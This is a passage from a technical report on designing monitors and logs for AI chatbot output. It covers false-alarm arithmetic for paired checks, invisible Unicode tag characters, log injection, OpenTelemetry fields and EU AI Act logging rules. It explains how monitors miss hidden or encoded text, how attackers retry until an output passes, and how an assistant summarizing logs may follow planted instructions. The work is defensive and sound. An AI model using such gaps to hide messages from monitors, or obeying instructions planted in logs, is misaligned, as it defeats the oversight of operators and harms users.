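| Their errors are independent | 99% | 1.99% | 19,900 |
| They never make the same error | 100% | 2% | 20,000 |

In the middle row, both checks miss a harmful output 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and both pass a harmless one 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time.

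Two real checks can fit one row of the table for harmful outputs and another for harmless ones. If they miss the same harmful outputs but raise false alarms on different harmless ones, adding the second check catches nothing new and doubles the false alarms.

Even if the two checks make independent errors, using both can create many more false alarms to review. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, and each check catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, one check would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. Flagging an output when either check does would catch 990 and raise about 19,880 false alarms. That is about 110 extra false alarms for each additional harmful output caught. At one minute each, reviewing the extra false alarms would take about 165 hours.

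The application could instead flag an output only if both checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this would flag 100 harmless outputs per million, but it would catch only 81% of the harmful ones.

The two checks are unlikely to be independent in practice, especially if the same classifier checks both the original and the normalized text. Normalization leaves most plain English unchanged, so the classifier would usually receive the same text twice and return the same result. If only 1% of harmful outputs differ between the two versions, the second check can raise the share caught from 90% to at most 91%.

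Two different classifiers can also make the same mistakes, particularly if their developers trained them on similar examples. If neither recognizes a dangerous instruction in plain English, changing the encoding won't help. Attackers make these shared mistakes more common because they can keep trying until a text passes both checks, so the average rates may not apply to them.

Schwarz recommends combining different kinds of checks to make shared failures less likely. A rule that detects invisible characters and a classifier that assesses meaning pair reasonably well because they tend to fail for different reasons. Their false alarms will probably overlap little, since the rule will flag emoji and Persian words while the classifier might flag a chemistry lesson. The combined false alarm rate would then be close to the sum of the two rates.

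### Too many harmless differences

An alarm for every difference would be worse, since ordinary text contains so many harmless ones. Even a warning about invisible characters can be a false alarm. osep_redmine (2023), in *Bug Report*, describes how Bitbucket, a code-hosting site, warned that a project's introductory file contained invisible characters that could have "unexpected and malicious results". The only character it highlighted was a no-break space beside a footnote's return link. The user suspected that Bitbucket's own markdown software had added the space.

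Murray warns that too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, which leads people to stop using the tool. His tool limits false alarms by first searching for suspicious passages, but it never compares hidden text that this search misses.

A monitor of AI output could instead start with the differences between the raw and rendered text. It could ignore differences with a known harmless explanation, such as a valid flag emoji, and judge both versions of the remaining texts. A person would need to review a text only if the two verdicts differed or the difference was serious in itself, such as a readable message in tag characters. An operator should test the list of ignored differences in every language the application supports.

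This approach also saves computation. Comparing two strings takes almost no time, while running a guard model on both versions of every answer doubles the computation. If only 2% of answers differ after harmless differences are set aside, and the guard judges a second version only for those, the extra computation is about 2%. The guard can judge both versions at the same time, so the delay doesn't have to double.

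Cleaning the text and delivering the cleaned version adds little computation, but the application has to hold text back until the monitor has approved it. Display restrictions cause less delay, since a rule such as never loading remote images doesn't require the monitor to finish first.

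## What should logs keep?

A live monitor has to decide quickly whether to let an answer through and can then discard its working copy, but a log has to be useful months later to someone who wasn't there. If a user complains that a chatbot gave a number that was far too small, the operator needs to know what the model produced, what the monitor judged and what the user saw. The model may have written 10⁵, the monitor may have judged 105 after normalization, and the user's app may have displayed either.

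If the log holds only one version of the text, an investigator can't tell where a mistake happened. Even that version may be unreliable, because the software that writes and stores logs often changes text.

### One flag in a logging pipeline

A log entry typically passes through a library that formats it, a program that forwards it and a database that stores it. The table shows what some common steps do to the Welsh flag emoji, a black flag followed by six invisible tag characters (28 bytes in UTF-8).

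| What the software does | What the log then contains | Can an investigator restore the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it as JSON escape codes | `\ud83c\udff4\udb40\udc67` and ten more codes, 84 characters in all | Yes, by decoding once |
| Puts that JSON inside more JSON | The same codes with doubled backslashes, 98 characters | Yes, by decoding twice |
| Mistakes the UTF-8 for Latin-1, an older encoding, and saves it again | 28 accented letters, symbols and control characters, now 56 bytes | Yes, after identifying the mistake |
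| Converts it to ASCII | Seven question marks | No |
| Deletes invisible formatting characters | A black flag | No |
| Cuts it off after 10 bytes | A black flag, an invisible g and half of the next character | No |
| Redacts the name in "Thanks, Megan" before the flag | The flag, one place further along because "[NAME]" is longer than "Megan" | Yes, but not the name |

An investigator who finds a plain black flag in the log can't tell whether the model wrote one, a cleaner deleted the tags, or a length limit cut them off.

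The order of the steps also matters. If the software cuts the text to 10 characters after writing the escape codes, it leaves `\ud83c\udf`, which ends in the middle of a code. A program that reads the log may then reject the whole entry.

Redaction can miss personal data that isn't in its usual form. The name Zoë, for example, may appear in a web address as `Zo%C3%AB`, so the redactor has to search a decoded copy too to catch it.

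### The log viewer is another renderer

People usually read logs in a browser, a terminal or a code editor, and each renders text differently. A reviewer's browser may show the Welsh flag when the user's phone showed a black one. If the log viewer displays escape codes, the reviewer sees neither flag. A viewer that formats markdown will hide link destinations from the reviewer, just as the chat application hid them from the user.

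A reviewer may therefore see neither the raw text nor what the user received, and have no sign that anything is missing. A log viewer can reduce this problem by offering a readable view alongside one that writes every unusual character as a code.

### Preventing forged and hidden entries

Text written to a log can also corrupt it. MITRE's *CWE-117* covers programs that log outside text without neutralizing its special characters. In MITRE's example, a web application logs any input it can't parse as a number. Someone submits "twenty-one" followed by line breaks and text formatted like a log entry, and the log then contains a false entry about a user logging out.

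According to MITRE, attackers can forge log entries to cover their tracks, distort statistics or blame someone else. Unexpected characters can also make a log unusable for the programs that process it. This old weakness still appears in new software. GCVE reproduces an August 2026 advisory about @logtape/syslog, a logging package that failed to escape control characters.

An AI answer could accidentally create false log entries. If a user asks how to read a server log, the model may well include a few sample lines. If the log that records the answer starts a new entry at every line break, those samples would look like real events.

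OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* warns that application event logging is often missing, disabled or poorly configured. According to a summary by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, the guide also tells developers to sanitize event data and encode it correctly for the log's format. OpenSSF applies this to usernames by accepting only approved characters and stopping early if a name contains any others.

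That works for usernames, but an AI answer can legitimately contain almost any character. Rejecting unusual answers would remove from the log the ones an investigator is most likely to need. It is better to encode the special characters and keep the answer. A secure-coding guide by dipsylala recommends encoding over deletion because encoding preserves evidence of an attack.

The guide also gives a pattern that deletes control characters and line separators. These include ordinary line breaks and tabs, so the pattern would turn a Python program into a single line that no longer runs. It would leave the Welsh flag intact, because the flag's tag characters aren't control characters. Neutralizing control characters protects the structure of the log, but the entries can still contain invisible text.

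Encoding preserves the original only if it is reversible. Suppose the logging software writes each line break as a backslash followed by n. Program code often contains those same two characters, so a reader of the log couldn't tell them from an encoded line break. JSON avoids the ambiguity by also doubling every backslash that was in the original:

| In the answer | In the JSON log |
|---|---|
| A line break | `\n` |
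| A backslash and the letter n | `\\n` |

A contributor to the coding wiki of SEI, a software research institute, argues that the logging software should do this encoding rather than the application that calls it. The right encoding depends on the log's format, and the logging software has that information. Third-party libraries may also write to the log without the application's involvement, and encoding in the logging software covers them too.

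### What telemetry leaves out

Many developers don't design their own log format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry, the data that programs send about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI specify which fields record a model's activity.

By default, these fields don't include the text. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists the core fields as the type of operation, the provider, the model and the number of tokens. A default record of the blue heart answer would show that GPT-4o wrote 14 tokens, but would contain none of the answer's 59 bytes.

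Developers have to switch on text capture themselves. Greptime (2026) shows that one line of Python starts collecting telemetry from OpenAI's models, but capturing the prompts and answers requires a separate setting. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions explains that text capture is off by default because the text may be sensitive, it can be very long, and sending a lot of it can slow an application down. According to TrueFoundry, the current version still leaves text capture to the developer.

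Switching on storage of the model's answer doesn't guarantee an exact copy. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields allows software to offer filtering and truncation of the stored answer. Some records may also store the answer as a JSON string, which can put JSON inside JSON. A separate field records why the model stopped writing. Its value can be "stop", meaning the model finished normally, even if the logging software later truncated the stored answer.

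The list has fields for an evaluator's score, label and explanation, so a monitor's verdict fits quite well. It has no fields for the normalized text, the normalizer's version or what the user's screen displayed, so a developer would have to add those. The conventions may change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives their status as "Development". It also specifies that existing software should not switch to a newer version by default, so two applications may record the same event differently.

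### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, so they don't cover most ordinary chatbots.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article gives a list of minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For those, the log must cover:

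- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for any other high-risk system. A developer could log a cleaned, shortened copy of each answer without breaking any explicit rule about the form of the text, but a regulator might still find that copy inadequate for identifying risks.

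Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same duty to deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both rules.

None of these duties apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set new dates:

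| Type of high-risk system | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

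Technical standards may eventually supply the details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has been published, and it covers quality management.

Six months of logs may not be enough for an investigation. The phishing campaign that used invisible characters surged on February 9, 2026, and Microsoft published its account in September. An organization that deleted its logs after six months would have lost those from the first week of the surge by mid-August.

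### A minimal record

The record below combines published advice to encode text reversibly, OpenTelemetry's fields for evaluations, and Schwarz's recommendation to record what normalization removes. No law or standard prescribes this record. Its entries are invented, for an answer containing only the Welsh flag.

| What to keep | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The original bytes, or a hash of them | 40 characters of Base64, starting `8J+PtPOg` | What the model produced |
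| The version judged, or a hash of it | A black flag | What the monitor read |
| The normalizer's name, version and settings | Cleaner 2.1 with Unicode 17, deletes default-ignorable characters | Why the two versions differ |
| The monitor's version and verdict | Guard 4, passed, read the whole text | What the monitor decided |
| The client that rendered the answer | Web app 8.3 in Firefox on Windows | What the user probably saw |

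The entries also need a timestamp and a shared identifier so an investigator can match them to one answer. If the application changes the text after the check, the record also needs the version delivered to the user.

The operator can save space by not storing the judged text in full. If the normalizer is deterministic, an investigator can recreate that text by running the same version of the normalizer, with the same Unicode data, on the original. A hash of the judged text would confirm that the rerun produced the same text.

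Replacing the original with a hash is riskier, because nobody can recover the answer from its hash. The hash can only confirm that a copy from elsewhere is exact. An honest user's copy may not match, because copying or a messaging app may have changed the text. A hash is therefore most useful when another system keeps the original bytes.

The client is the weakest part of the record, because an investigator who knows the app and browser can only approximate what the user saw. A screenshot from the user's device would be better evidence, but it would be intrusive and take far more storage. A company that only supplies the model may not know which client the user had.

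### Storage, privacy and replay

Text takes little space to store compared with pictures. Suppose a service writes a million answers a day, averaging 2,000 bytes each. The originals take 2 gigabytes a day, or about 365 gigabytes over six months. Storing them in Base64 adds a third, bringing the total to about 487 gigabytes. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes alone would need about 6 gigabytes, though a hash of the Welsh flag alone would be longer than the original. Agents that read and write long files would produce much more text, so storing only hashes could save them a significant amount of space.

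Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. OpenTelemetry warns that stored answers are likely to contain personal data, and a complete log of a popular chatbot would be a valuable target for thieves. Hashing doesn't fully solve this, because anyone who obtains the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the hash also uses a secret key.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. Most staff would use a redacted one, while the originals stay encrypted in a separate store that only a few investigators can open. The software has to save or hash the original before it redacts anything. The operator can delete the originals sooner, if the law permits, but then cannot settle later disputes about individual characters.

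Stored text can also do harm when someone opens it. *Log Injection*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that scripts and control characters in a log can compromise the log viewer or other programs that process the log. If a logged answer contains an image address with private data in it, a viewer that loads images could send the data out again months later. An AI assistant that summarizes logs may also follow instructions hidden in them.

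Log viewers should show stored answers as inert text by default and render them only in a program with no network access. Storing answers in Base64 adds some protection because an ordinary viewer shows only meaningless letters and digits. But staff can't search the encoded text for a word, and a scanner that doesn't decode Base64, such as Model Armor, can't check it. Any tool that decodes it for a search or scan must treat the result as untrusted text.
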